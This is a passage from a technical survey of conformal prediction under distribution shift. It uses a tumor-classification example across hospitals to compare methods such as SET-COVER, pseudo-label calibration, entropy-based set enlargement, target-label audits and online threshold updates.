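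The running example shows what the procedure can miss. Suppose the image features reveal only which hospital a tumor came from, and the smallest protected group is a fifth of the pooled tumors. The worst group is then B, so the procedure raises the threshold to 1.8, which corresponds to a χ² radius of about 0.33 around the pooled data. Recall at C is 45%, the same as under the union. Cauchois and colleagues call their method for estimating plausible shifts heuristic and say the right level of robustness is an open question.

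Even a measured divergence can be a poor guide to lost coverage, because a large change in the inputs may have little effect on the scores. Another test used nine regression datasets with shifted inputs and a χ² radius of 0.01 throughout. Average coverage on the airfoil data was above the 95% target, although the divergence there was 3.65.

#### Distances between known hospitals

A developer could also leave out each known hospital in turn, measure the distance between its scores and the nearest mixture of the others' scores, and use the largest distance as ρ. With only hospitals A and B, the total variation distance is 0.5, so the threshold is infinite.

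With more hospitals, this method works if the hospitals, including the new one, are exchangeable. If there are m known hospitals, the probability that the new one is farther from them than the largest measured distance is then at most 1/(m+1). With 19 known hospitals and exactly known score distributions, the resulting range includes the new hospital with probability at least 95%.

But under the same assumption, the largest of the 19 hospitals' own thresholds is already high enough with probability at least 95%. The distance-based threshold is never lower, because it has to reach coverage of 1−α+ρ, rather than 1−α, at every known hospital. Measuring distances therefore makes the prediction sets larger without improving this guarantee.

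A range is more useful when its size comes from outside knowledge. If a new hospital is identical to a known one except that an audit has found errors in at most 2% of its labels, ρ = 0.02 is justified. Without such knowledge, the developer can report how large a shift can be before a given threshold no longer keeps recall on target. At a threshold of 1.9, for example, recall is at least 90% at any hospital whose distribution of tumor scores is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of a mixture of A and B.

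## Training a classifier for recall in every domain

Most of the methods so far adjust the threshold of a finished model. If tumors at hospital B score high, the developer has to raise the threshold to cover them, and the sets at hospital A may grow too. Training a different model might instead give B's tumors lower scores. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, by Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, presents a training method called SET-COVER (Set Coverage Optimized with Empirical Robustness), along with the VC results on how many training domains a developer needs.

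### The training problem

SET-COVER trains a neural network with one output f_y(x) for each label y. A label enters the prediction set if its output is at least zero. The goal is to minimize the average set size over all training examples, subject to one constraint for every training domain k and label y:

share of domain k's examples of label y whose set omits y ≤ α.

At α = 0.1, the constraints require a min-recall of at least 90% in every training domain. With 20 domains and two labels, there are 40 constraints.

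If the developer could move only the threshold of a fixed model, the solution would be the union of the hospitals' prediction sets, with a threshold of 1.8 in the running example. Improving on the union therefore requires changing the scores. Suppose B's tumors score high because the model relies on a color that B's scanner distorts. A model that relied on the shape of the nuclei instead might give tumor scores uniform on [0, 1.2] at both hospitals. A threshold of 1.08 would then be enough, and the set would include "tumor" only when its probability was at least 34%, compared with 17% under the union. If benign slides kept their scores, the sets would be smaller.

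### From counts to hinge penalties

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, makes many small changes that each reduce a loss. It can't optimize set size and recall directly, because a small change in an output usually leaves every prediction set unchanged. SET-COVER therefore replaces both with hinge penalties, which change gradually with the output.

| Output f | Label in the set? | Penalty for including the label, max(0, 1+f) | Penalty for omitting it, max(0, 1−f) |
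|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | No | 0 | 3 |
| −0.5 | No | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 3 | 0 |

The omission penalty is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the set omits the label. So if its average over a hospital's tumors is at most 0.1, the sets omit "tumor" for at most 10% of them. This condition is stricter than the original one. If every tumor at a hospital had an output of 0.5, recall would be 100%, but the average penalty would be 0.5, above the limit of 0.1.

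### A multiplier for each domain and label

The constraints enter the loss through Lagrange multipliers, which set a price for each kind of omission. Write C_{k,y} for the multiplier of domain k and label y. For a training example from domain k, each label y adds to the loss

- max(0, 1 + f_y(x)) if y is not the true label
- C_{k,y} · max(0, 1 − f_y(x)) if y is the true label.

The original formulation also applied the inclusion penalty to the true label. Tsibulsky and colleagues removed that term because training was more stable without it. In their comparison, the original did not consistently give smaller sets, and its coverage was somewhat lower on two datasets. The two versions are equivalent for a network flexible enough to minimize the loss at every image, provided every multiplier in the original is larger by one, so the difference comes from the training process.

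The multipliers determine how probable a label must be to enter the set. If a label has the same multiplier C in every domain, such a flexible network includes it when its probability exceeds 1/(1+C). At the starting value of C = 5, the cut-off is 17%.

Training alternates between the network and the multipliers. With a 90% target, it works as follows:

1. Set every multiplier to 5.
2. Train the network on 500 batches of examples with the multipliers fixed.
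3. Measure the actual recall r of each label in each training domain.
4. Multiply each C_{k,y} by 1.9 − r, and double the result if r is below 90%.
5. Return to step 2. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at the end of every pass through the data as well.

If tumor recall at B is 80%, B's multiplier rises by a factor of 2 × 1.1 = 2.2, from 5 to 11. If recall at A is 100%, A's multiplier falls by a factor of 0.9, from 5 to 4.5. B's multiplier would need seven or eight updates with perfect recall to return to about 5. A recall of 89.9% doubles the multiplier, while 90.1% barely lowers it. The rule therefore favors recall over small sets, which may be why SET-COVER often exceeds its target.

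The multipliers now imply a cut-off of 8% for B and 18% for A. If the hospital can be identified from the image, the network can use the lower cut-off only for images that look like B's. A's sets then stay small, unlike with the union. If the two hospitals' images are indistinguishable, a higher multiplier for B also enlarges A's sets.

The extra work adds about 30% to training time. On the pathology data, SET-COVER took 133 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 98 for an ordinary classifier.

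### The comparison on WILDS

Tsibulsky and colleagues tested SET-COVER on four datasets from the WILDS benchmark. *Wilds* (2020) introduced the benchmark, which has ten datasets with real distribution shifts, each with its own evaluation metrics and train-test split. Part of the motivation was that robustness to one kind of shift, such as artificially corrupted images, need not carry over to another, such as images from a different dataset.

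| Dataset | Task | Domain | Training domains | Test domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | Tumor or no tumor in a small patch of tissue | Patient | 20 | 20 |
| FMoW | Three types of land or building use in satellite images | Region and year | 20 | 18 |
| iWildCam | Three classes of camera-trap photograph | Camera location | 80 | 40 |
| Amazon | One to five stars for a product review | Reviewer | 500 | 100 |

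The test domains were new to every method. The target was 90% recall for each label in each domain, and the results are averages over five random seeds. The comparison included five methods:

- The single-label classifier is an ordinary network that returns its most probable label.
- Pooled calibration on the same data adapts the equal-weight pooling of Dunn and colleagues. It chooses one threshold per label so that recall averages 90% across domains, using the data that trained the network.
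- Pooled calibration on separate domains chooses its thresholds in the same way, but fits the network on some of the training domains and calibrates on the others.
- Robust Conformal computes a threshold for each label in each training domain and includes a label that passes any of its thresholds, which is the union construction with per-label recall.
- SET-COVER trains the prediction sets directly.

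The table gives the median min-recall and the median of the average set sizes across test domains, followed by the share of domains with a min-recall of at least 90%.

| Dataset | Method | Median min-recall | Median set size | Domains reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | Single label | 93% | 1.00 | 63% ± 11 |
| | Pooled, same data | 88% | 1.07 | 45% ± 10 |
| | Pooled, separate domains | 81% | 1.24 | 33% ± 19 |
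| | Robust Conformal | 98% | 1.79 | 93% ± 5 |
| | SET-COVER | 96% | 1.05 | 71% ± 14 |
| FMoW | Single label | 76% | 1.00 | 8% ± 6 |
| | Pooled, same data | 81% | 1.01 | 7% ± 4 |
| | Pooled, separate domains | 83% | 1.10 | 23% ± 10 |
| | Robust Conformal | 89% | 1.17 | 43% ± 15 |
| | SET-COVER | 91% | 1.10 | 72% ± 22 |
| iWildCam | Single label | 99% | 1.00 | 71% ± 3 |
| | Pooled, same data | 92% | 0.92 | 53% ± 6 |
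| | Pooled, separate domains | 99% | 1.14 | 73% ± 6 |
| | Robust Conformal | 99% | 2.00 | 86% ± 7 |
| | SET-COVER | 99% | 1.01 | 82% ± 9 |

SET-COVER did best on FMoW, where it reached the target of 90% recall in more domains than Robust Conformal and with smaller prediction sets. With the same target, pooled calibration reached 90% recall for every label in fewer than a quarter of the new domains.

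On Camelyon, Robust Conformal reached the target for far more patients, but most of its sets were uninformative. They averaged 1.79 labels out of a possible two, so at least 79% of them contained both. Without using the images, one could list both labels for a random 95% of patches and neither for the rest, which would give an expected recall of 95% for every patient and an average set size of 1.9. SET-COVER's sets averaged 1.05 labels, but 29% of patients still fell short of the target.

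### Why pooled calibration did worse than a single label

On Camelyon, the single-label classifier reached 90% min-recall for 63% of patients, compared with 45% and 33% for the two pooled methods. This is surprising because calibration is supposed to improve coverage, and the pooled methods' prediction sets were slightly larger on average.

Calibration can lower recall as well as raise it. If a classifier's average recall is already above 90%, a threshold chosen for 90% average recall is stricter than the classifier's own decision rule. Suppose a single-label classifier has tumor recalls of 99%, 97%, 95%, 92% and 87% for five patients. The average is 94%, and four patients are above 90%. A stricter threshold that lowers every patient's recall by 4 points brings the average to exactly 90%, but leaves only three patients above 90%. Min-recall is harder to satisfy because both labels have to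 pass. If each label passed for half of the patients independently of the other, only a quarter of patients would pass on both.

If this explanation is right, pooled calibration should do worst relative to the single label when the target is low, because there is then more recall to give up. Tsibulsky and colleagues also ran the comparison with targets of 80% and 95%. The table shows the share of domains that reached each target. (The 80% and 95% columns appear to count domains at the changed target, because the single-label classifier's share moves with it.)

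| Method | Camelyon, 80% | Camelyon, 90% | Camelyon, 95% | FMoW, 80% | FMoW, 90% | FMoW, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | 75% | 63% | 48% | 42% | 8% | 3% |
| Pooled, same data | 38% | 45% | 50% | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| Pooled, separate domains | 45% | 33% | 26% | 16% | 23% | 14% |
| Robust Conformal | 90% | 93% | 93% | 50% | 43% | 64% |
| SET-COVER | 71% | 71% | 65% | 94% | 72% | 53% |

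Pooled calibration on the same data fits the pattern. On Camelyon, it was 37 points behind the single label at the 80% target and 18 points behind at 90%, but 2 points ahead at 95%. At the 80% target, its sets averaged 0.81 labels, so at least 19% of them were empty and therefore missed the true label.

Pooled calibration on separate domains did worse than the single label on Camelyon at every target, so it must have had another problem too. Splitting the 20 patients left fewer for fitting the network, so the network was probably worse. It also left only a few for calibration, so the thresholds depended heavily on which patients were chosen.

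Amazon is a more extreme example. With a 90% target, pooled calibration on the same data listed an average of 4.31 of the five possible ratings but reached the target for only 63% of reviewers. The single-label classifier reached it for 68% with one rating per review. Its median min-recall was 100%, probably because Tsibulsky and colleagues removed every combination of domain and label with fewer than 100 examples, which may have left many reviewers with only their most frequent rating. A classifier that always answered "five stars" would have perfect min-recall for a reviewer whose remaining reviews all had five stars. Pooled thresholds lower that recall, and the extra ratings in the set cannot make up for it.

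A simple repair, which none of the five methods uses, is to add the classifier's most probable label to every pooled set. Recall for every label in every domain is then at least as high as the single-label classifier's, so at least as many domains reach the target.

### How much SET-COVER improves on simpler methods

The shares vary a lot between seeds because there are so few test domains. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five seeds, SET-COVER's lead over Robust Conformal on FMoW is 29 points with a standard error of about 12. Its lead over the single-label classifier on Camelyon is 8 points with a standard error of about 8, so chance could explain it. At the 80% target on Camelyon, the single-label classifier was slightly ahead.

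The improvement on Amazon is clearer. SET-COVER reached the 80% target for 98% of reviewers and the 95% target for 97%, while the single-label classifier reached each target for 69%. SET-COVER's sets contained about three of the five ratings on average. Robust Conformal reached the target for every reviewer, but its sets averaged more than four ratings.

Training the sets directly with SET-COVER had almost no advantage over calibrating an ordinary network with Robust Conformal in a simulation where each domain had its own random covariance matrix. With ten features, SET-COVER reached 90% min-recall in 92% of new domains with an average set size of 1.23, while Robust Conformal reached it in 94% with a size of 1.24. With 50 features, SET-COVER reached the target in 68% of domains and Robust Conformal in 71%, and SET-COVER's sets were slightly smaller. Both did much better than pooled calibration,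 which again reached the target in fewer domains than predicting a single label did.

Tsibulsky and colleagues also compared SET-COVER with four established methods for training single-label classifiers to work across domains, such as invariant risk minimization, which looks for features whose relation to the label is stable. On Camelyon and iWildCam, none of the four reached the target in more domains than the ordinary single-label classifier did. On FMoW, the best of them reached it in 20% of domains, compared with 81% for SET-COVER in a separate set of runs. However, classifiers trained with these four methods must choose one label, so they can't give several labels for an ambiguous image.

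### Few labels, shared hospitals and no calibration step

The tasks were easier than many real ones. For FMoW and iWildCam, the comparison kept only the three most common classes, although the full datasets have 62 and 182. Min-recall is harder to achieve with more labels, because one label with low recall is enough to fail a domain. The comparison also left out rare combinations of domain and label, where missed diagnoses are most likely to go unnoticed.

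On Camelyon, the new patients generally came from familiar hospitals, whereas the WILDS version of this dataset is about identifying tumors across different hospitals.

The networks were also old by 2025 standards. The image experiments used ResNet-18, an architecture from 2016, and the Amazon experiment used averaged features from BERT, a language model from 2018. A stronger network might raise recall for every method, and these results don't show whether SET-COVER would still lead.

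Robust Conformal was at a disadvantage because it computed its thresholds on data also used to train the network, which probably made them too strict. Fresh calibration data would raise the thresholds, increasing both recall on new domains and set size.

SET-COVER has a similar weakness because it updates the multipliers using recall on its own training examples. If the network memorizes B's training tumors, recall on them approaches 100% and the multiplier falls, even if the network misses many of B's other tumors. The paper extends its theory to limited data within each domain, but only for linear rules under the same Gaussian assumption, not for a deep network like ResNet-18.

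A classifier can reach the target in a domain and still fail on a subset of patients there. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies such subsets in several benchmarks, including WILDS. In chest X-ray diagnosis, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

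No independent replication of SET-COVER appears to have come out by October 2026, although Tsibulsky and colleagues released their code. Shalit has since co-authored *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026), which applies a related idea to treatment policies. These policies conventionally recommend a single intervention to each patient, and the paper lets them output a set instead. This is a different problem from recall in unseen domains.

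A developer could combine SET-COVER with a calibration step that does have a guarantee. The developer would train on some domains, use the negative of each output as a score, and choose one threshold for all labels using the other domains, as Duchi and colleagues do with whole domains. In Camelyon, the developer could train the network on 11 of the 20 training patients and calibrate it on the other 9. If patients are exchangeable, using the largest of the nine patients' thresholds would give a new patient at least a 90% chance of reaching the recall target on their own sample of patches. The network would have little more than half of the patients to learn from, and its sets would probably be larger than the 1.05 labels in the experiment.

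## What data from the new domain can and cannot establish

A developer who doesn't know how a new hospital relates to the known ones can collect slides there. Unlabeled slides cost little, but labeling each one takes a pathologist's time. The developer therefore needs to know what unlabeled slides can establish, and how many labels are needed to establish the rest.

Reweighting uses unlabeled slides, but it is valid only under covariate shift. Other methods use the classifier's outputs on the new hospital's slides to try to estimate how much harder those slides are to classify.

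### Pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is the classifier's most probable label for an unlabeled image, treated as if it were the true one. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, analyze calibration on such labels. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on the new hospital's slides and record its top label for each.
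2. Compute each slide's score at that label.
3. Calibrate on these scores as usual.

The top label always has the lowest score, so every wrong pseudo-label makes a score too low, and the threshold tends to be too low as well. Siahkali and colleagues use a score equal to the highest raw output among the other labels minus the raw output of the label itself, so it is at most zero for the top label and at least zero for all others. A threshold computed from pseudo-labels is then never above zero. Apart from ties, each prediction set contains only the top label or is empty, which does not help with a doubtful slide.

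The loss of coverage is at most the classifier's error rate at the new hospital, because a correct pseudo-label has exactly the true label's score. If the classifier gets 30% of the new slides wrong, a 90% target guarantees only 60%. The developer doesn't know this error rate, so Siahkali and colleagues bound it with three assumptions. Labels must be equally common in both domains, the images of each label may move by at most a distance ρ, and the score may change by at most L per unit of distance. In a slightly simplified form, their bound is

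coverage ≥ 1 − α − (loss on source data) − Lρ.

The loss is 1 for every wrong prediction and a fraction of 1 for correct predictions with a small margin, so its average is never below the error rate. The value of ρ has to come from outside knowledge, such as a limit on sensor noise.

Siahkali and colleagues propose two corrections. The first adds a fixed amount to the threshold. This enlarges the prediction sets, but it can make the guaranteed limit on the loss of coverage as small as the developer likes. To choose the amount, the developer needs an upper bound on the classifier's loss in the new domain. The second correction raises the threshold by replacing the pseudo-label with a random label whenever the classifier is uncertain. The developer uses labeled source data to find the least randomization that restores coverage on that data, then applies the same rule to the new domain. Coverage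 is never lower than with plain pseudo-labels, but it may still fall below the target.

These methods were tested on standard image datasets with altered appearance and added noise. The table gives coverage for an 80% target, with average set size in parentheses.

| Dataset and noise level | Source labels | Pseudo-labels | Partly random pseudo-labels | True target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 digits), 2.00 | 27.6% (0.50) | 34.7% (0.82) | 43.7% (1.22) | 81.3% (5.45) |
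| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 1.05 | 48.1% (0.95) | 43.7% (0.80) | 87.9% (4.32) | 79.4% (3.05) |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 0.30 | 75.5% (2.46) | 53.3% (0.79) | 95.4% (18.80) | 81.3% (3.54) |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, calibrating with plain pseudo-labels did worse than keeping the original threshold at every noise level reported. Partly random pseudo-labels did much better on average, but they left coverage far too low on the noisiest digits and made the prediction sets five times larger than necessary on CIFAR-100. A developer without target labels could not have told which of these problems had occurred.

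Angelman, Nizhar and Goldberger (2025) are more optimistic in *Calibrating Without Labels*. Their pseudo-label method needs no source data, and they report coverage comparable to calibration on true labels across more than 100 domain shifts. Pseudo-labels can evidently work on many benchmarks, but a hospital still has to know whether its own shift resembles the ones tested.

### Larger sets when the classifier is uncertain

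Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, keep the source threshold and adjust the scores. (A revised version appeared in 2025 as *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*.) They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. Across their datasets, the classifier gave the true label a lower probability on average where entropy was higher. For a 90% target, the method works as follows:

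1. Compute the entropy for each unlabeled image from the new domain, and let u be the 90th percentile.
2. If u is above 1, multiply every label's probability by u, or by u² in a stronger version.
3. Include each label whose adjusted probability reaches the original cut-off.

In the first example, the laboratory's threshold included labels with probabilities of at least 0.28. With u = 1.5, the cut-off would in effect fall to 0.19, or to 0.12 if u is squared. But with three diagnoses and natural logarithms, entropy cannot exceed 1.10, so the cut-off could fall only to 0.25, or to 0.23 with squaring. With two labels, entropy never exceeds 0.69 and the method changes nothing. The method therefore suits problems with many labels better than two-label problems such as "tumor or no tumor".

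Another version also updates the network to lower the entropy of its predictions on the new images. This can shrink the prediction sets, but it makes the network more confident whether or not it is right. The table shows coverage and average set size in the 2024 tests, with a 90% coverage target and the squared adjustment.

| Dataset | Original method | Adjusted scores | Adjusted scores, updated network |
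|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 81% (2.5) | 91% (7.6) | 91% (8.7) |
| iWildCam | 84% (3.9) | 88% (5.5) | 89% (5.6) |
| FMoW | 87% (6.2) | 96% (15.3) | 94% (16.4) |
| ImageNet-R, drawings and other renditions | 50% (3.4) | 72% (23.3) | 80% (16.1) |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that networks tend to misclassify | 3% (3.4) | 27% (15.1) | 30% (10.1) |

The adjustment brought coverage close to or above the target on the first three datasets. On ImageNet-A, coverage stayed at 30% or below, as one would expect if the network often assigns high probability to wrong labels. Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no coverage guarantee.

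### Two hospitals with the same images

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that, without an assumption about the shift, any method that guarantees coverage for every label using only unlabeled slides must sometimes return larger prediction sets than necessary. Their proof divides the images into two regions.

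Suppose 90% of a new hospital's images are dark and 10% are pale. The score for "tumor" is uniform on [0, 1] over the dark images and on [2, 3] over the pale ones. The developer knows all of this exactly, but two hospitals fit the description:

- At hospital F, a random one in nine of the dark images shows a tumor, and none of the pale ones do. All tumors have scores below 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 90% recall.
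- At hospital G, the dark images have the same labels as at F, but every pale image shows a tumor. Half of the tumors are now pale, and 90% recall requires a threshold of 2.8.

A method without labels receives the same data from both hospitals, so it must treat their images alike. To reach 90% recall at G, it must include "tumor" in the sets for at least 80% of the pale images, even if it does so for every dark image that shows a tumor. At F, where no pale image shows a tumor, it then includes the label unnecessarily for at least 8% of all images. The average set at F is therefore at least 0.08 labels larger than it needs to be. If 40% of the images were pale and dark images with tumors still made up 10% of all images, the excess would be at least 0.35 labels.

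The argument also covers methods that use randomness or a separate threshold for every image. More unlabeled slides would only confirm that 10% of the images are pale. A different obstacle rules out coverage at every input, because a finite sample may miss a rare image. Here the problem would remain even if the developer had unlimited data from the known hospitals and unlimited unlabeled images from the new one.

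An assumption about the shift helps if it rules out F or G. Under covariate shift, pale images at the known hospitals show whether pale means tumor, provided such images occur there. Under label shift, the share of tumors that are pale is the same as at the known hospitals, so per-label thresholds from those hospitals remain correct. In a simulation of pure label shift, Han and colleagues found that such thresholds kept coverage at about 89% for the worst class. Siahkali and colleagues assume that label frequencies stay the same, which would also rule out at least one hospital, because tumors make up 10% of the images at F and 20% at G. Unlabeled slides can sometimes contradict such an assumption, but they can't confirm it.

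### Source thresholds on real shifts

Han and colleagues also measured the effect of keeping thresholds from the source domain. They used NTU RGB+D 60, a collection of skeleton recordings of 60 human actions, and several image datasets with CLIP, one of the vision-language models that Sharma and Dutta audited. The table compares a single threshold with separate thresholds for each class, with an arrow from the first to the second. All thresholds were set using source labels and a 90% target.

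| Shift | Classes | Average coverage | Worst-class coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU, new people | 60 | 88.1% → 88.1% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| NTU, new camera angles | 60 | 92.4% → 92.8% | 80.3% → 87.5% | 4.17 → 5.21 |
| NTU to N-UCLA, a different sensor | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100, added noise | 100 | 83.8% → 82.4% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.56 → 3.61 |
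| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

Average coverage on Office-Home was 98.1%, well above the target, but coverage for the worst class was only 19.2%. The average was high probably because most photographs were easier to classify than clip art. A developer looking only at the average would have thought the threshold too cautious. Separate thresholds raised the worst class's coverage to 86.4% but made the prediction sets about twice as large.

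Separate thresholds made almost no difference when both the dataset and the sensor changed. On DomainNet they nearly tripled the size of the prediction sets and helped the worst class, but the average over the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%. Han and colleagues point out that you can't predict from the source thresholds which of these outcomes will occur. Averaging each class over ten random splits before picking the worst reduces the role of chance but does not remove it.

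### Auditing the new hospital with labels

If the developer can label slides from the new hospital, ordinary per-label calibration works there without any assumption about the shift. But if there are many labels and only nine slides for each, the minimum at α = 0.1, some labels will probably have recall well below 90%.

Han and colleagues therefore propose a target audit, which guarantees recall for all labels at once with a stated confidence. Let K be the number of labels and δ the permitted probability of failure. For each label, the developer:

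1. Draws m slides with that label at random from the new hospital and sorts their true-label scores.
2. Finds the smallest rank k for which a binomial variable with m trials and success probability 1−α is at least k with probability at most δ/(2K).
3. Uses the k-th smallest score as the threshold, or an infinite threshold if no rank qualifies.

To see why this works, let q be the correct 90% threshold for one label at the new hospital. The audit's threshold is too low only if at least k of the m scores fall below q. Each score does so with probability 0.9 (for continuous scores), so the second step limits the probability of this error to δ/(2K). The probability that any of the K labels gets too low a threshold is therefore at most δ/2. The other half of δ allows for the chance that some threshold is too high by more than a set limit.

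#### How many labels are necessary

The highest rank, k = m, gives the safest finite threshold. It is too low only if all m scores fall below q, which has probability 0.9^m. For 60 labels and δ = 0.05, the permitted probability is 0.05/120, or about 0.00042. Since 0.9^73 is 0.00046 and 0.9^74 is 0.00041, the audit needs at least 74 slides per label for every threshold to be finite.

| Number of labels | Permitted error per label | Slides per label | Total |
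|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83% | 46 | 138 |
| 60 | 0.042% | 74 | 4,440 |
| 345 | 0.0072% | 91 | 31,395 |

A developer who cares about recall but not overshooting could allow an error of δ/K per label. With 60 labels, 68 slides per label would then be enough.

In the running example, the classifier has two labels, so the audit needs 42 tumor slides and 42 benign ones from hospital C. The threshold for "tumor" is the highest of the 42 tumor scores. On average, this threshold is 3.9 and recall is 98%, compared with only 45% when taking the union of the sets from A and B. The correct threshold for 90% recall is 3.6, so the audit makes the sets somewhat too large.

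Getting closer to the correct threshold requires many more labeled slides. If recall may exceed 90% by at most η, the number of slides needed per label grows in proportion to log(K/δ)/η², where K is the number of labels. For 60 labels and η = 5 percentage points, a normal approximation with a correction for skewness gives about 1,200 slides per label, and for η = 2.5 points it gives more than 5,000. The number per label grows only logarithmically with K, but the total is K times that number.

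No method that sets a threshold per class from fixed numbers of labels can improve on the audit's growth rate, K·log K/η², in the worst case. This follows from a construction in which Han and colleagues pair up the classes and let a hidden coin flip decide which class in each pair has slightly higher scores. Accurate thresholds for every class would reveal the result of every flip. Identifying one result takes on the order of 1/η² labels, and getting all K/2 right at once adds a factor of log K.

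When samples are small, confidence in coverage requires larger prediction sets. On the NTU recordings of new people, Han and colleagues compared the audit with ordinary per-label calibration on the same target labels. The audit's sets were 4.4 times as large with 79 labels per action and 2.25 times as large with 149. Ordinary calibration can also undercover when labels are few. With 19 per action, its coverage for the weakest tenth of actions averaged 75.7%, below the 79.3% achieved with thresholds from the much larger source dataset. Calibrating on target labels began to give higher coverage than the source thresholds at about 42 labels per action.

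#### Rare labels

These counts assume that the developer can draw slides separately for each diagnosis. If slides arrive in random order, a rare diagnosis determines how many a pathologist has to label. A laboratory with three diagnoses needs 46 slides of invasive carcinoma, and if 2% of slides show it, the pathologist has to label about 2,300 slides on average to find them.

Han and colleagues simulated this with 345 classes, the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest. They labeled 31,395 random examples, which would have given each class the 91 it needed if they had been spread evenly. On average, 59% of the thresholds were infinite.

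Labeling only the slides that the classifier flags as invasive would make the threshold too low for the cancers it tends to miss, because the slides it recognizes have low scores. Drawing at random from past cases with a recorded diagnosis avoids this problem, as long as the diagnoses are reliable and the past cases resemble future ones.

#### Adding labels from the known hospitals

Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, supplement a small number of target labels with source labels. They allow the probability of a diagnosis given the image to differ between the old hospital and the new one, but assume that ranking patients by this probability gives the same order at both. Under this assumption, a classifier trained at the old hospital still ranks patients correctly at the new one, and only the cut-off needs to change.

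Their method computes this cut-off from both hospitals' slides, weighted to account for the difference between them, and guarantees recall for every label. The guarantee requires the exact density ratio between the two hospitals' images within each label. Estimating that ratio takes labeled slides from the new hospital, which are scarce.

### Learning where the old classifier fails

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use target labels differently. Standard calibration on these labels already gives 90% average coverage in the new domain, but it may cover nearly all the easy patients and few of the hard ones. Zhou and colleagues train a second model, the audit model, to tell them apart:

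1. Split the labeled target data into two parts.
2. On the first part, record whether the old classifier's top label was right, and train the audit model to predict this.
3. Use its predictions to adjust the prediction sets, and calibrate on the second part.

One version replaces the old classifier's probabilities with ones based on the audit model's estimate of how likely the old classifier is to be right. With two labels, if that estimate is 60%, the old classifier's top label gets a probability of 0.6 and the other label gets 0.4. Ordinary split calibration then guarantees average coverage, however poor the audit model is.

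Another version keeps the original scores and applies the quantile regression of Gibbs and colleagues to groups such as "predicted chance of being right at most 70%". This guarantees 90% coverage in every such group. For groups that use the true chance instead, Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − (1+α) · (share of patients in the wrong group)/(size of the group).

If a group contains 20% of patients and the audit model puts 2% of all patients on the wrong side of the cut-off, the bound is 90% − 1.1 × 2/20, or 79%.

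They tested both versions on tumor images from Camelyon17, mixing images from the old classifier's own hospital with images from a second one. When a quarter of the images came from the second hospital, every method had about 90% average coverage. But among images where they estimated the old classifier was right less than a third of the time, standard calibration had only 34% coverage. The version with new probabilities had 89%, and its sets were slightly smaller on average (1.07 labels instead of 1.14). Retraining the classifier gave 88% coverage with larger sets (1.27 labels).

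The improvement required larger prediction sets on CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the images had severely altered contrast. With 2,000 target labels, coverage of the least reliable group rose from 46% to 89%. The audit model had learned to recognize hard images but not to classify them, so this group's sets listed more than eight of the ten classes.

Neither version guarantees recall for each diagnosis. A developer who needs that should use Han and colleagues' audit or calibrate each label separately.

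### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

Both audits assume that the new hospital stays the same after the labels are collected. Online conformal methods instead change the threshold after every patient. A simple version raises the threshold by 0.09 when the set omits the true label and lowers it by 0.01 when the set includes that label. One omission then offsets nine inclusions, which corresponds to 90% coverage.

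Suppose a developer starts with the pooled threshold of 1.0 at hospital C and applies this rule to its tumor patients. After about 100 tumors, recall has typically risen from 25% to 85%, and the threshold is still rising toward 3.6. Each missed tumor beyond the permitted 10% raises the threshold by 0.1, so reaching 3.6 takes 26 more missed tumors than the target allows. Larger steps would reduce this number but make the threshold less stable afterward.

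The same arithmetic gives a guarantee under any shift. Scores at C lie between 0 and 4, so the threshold can't move far outside that range before the rule pushes it back. It can therefore rise by about 4 at most, which allows roughly 40 extra omissions. That adds about 4 percentage points to the omission rate over 1,000 tumors, or 0.4 points over 10,000.

Adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), the best-known online method, changes the working error rate instead of the threshold. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) describes later refinements, mostly to the step size. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) studies both sudden changes at unknown times and gradual drift. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) argues that most methods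 adapt slowly because they never revise earlier predictions. Its method recomputes those predictions as new data arrive, and the paper reports intervals up to about 30% narrower, though only for regression.

Online methods guarantee average coverage over the whole sequence of patients, not coverage for each patient. A hospital could have 80% coverage one month and 100% the next and still meet the target. To control recall, the developer would have to update a separate threshold for each diagnosis, and the threshold for a rare disease would adapt very slowly.

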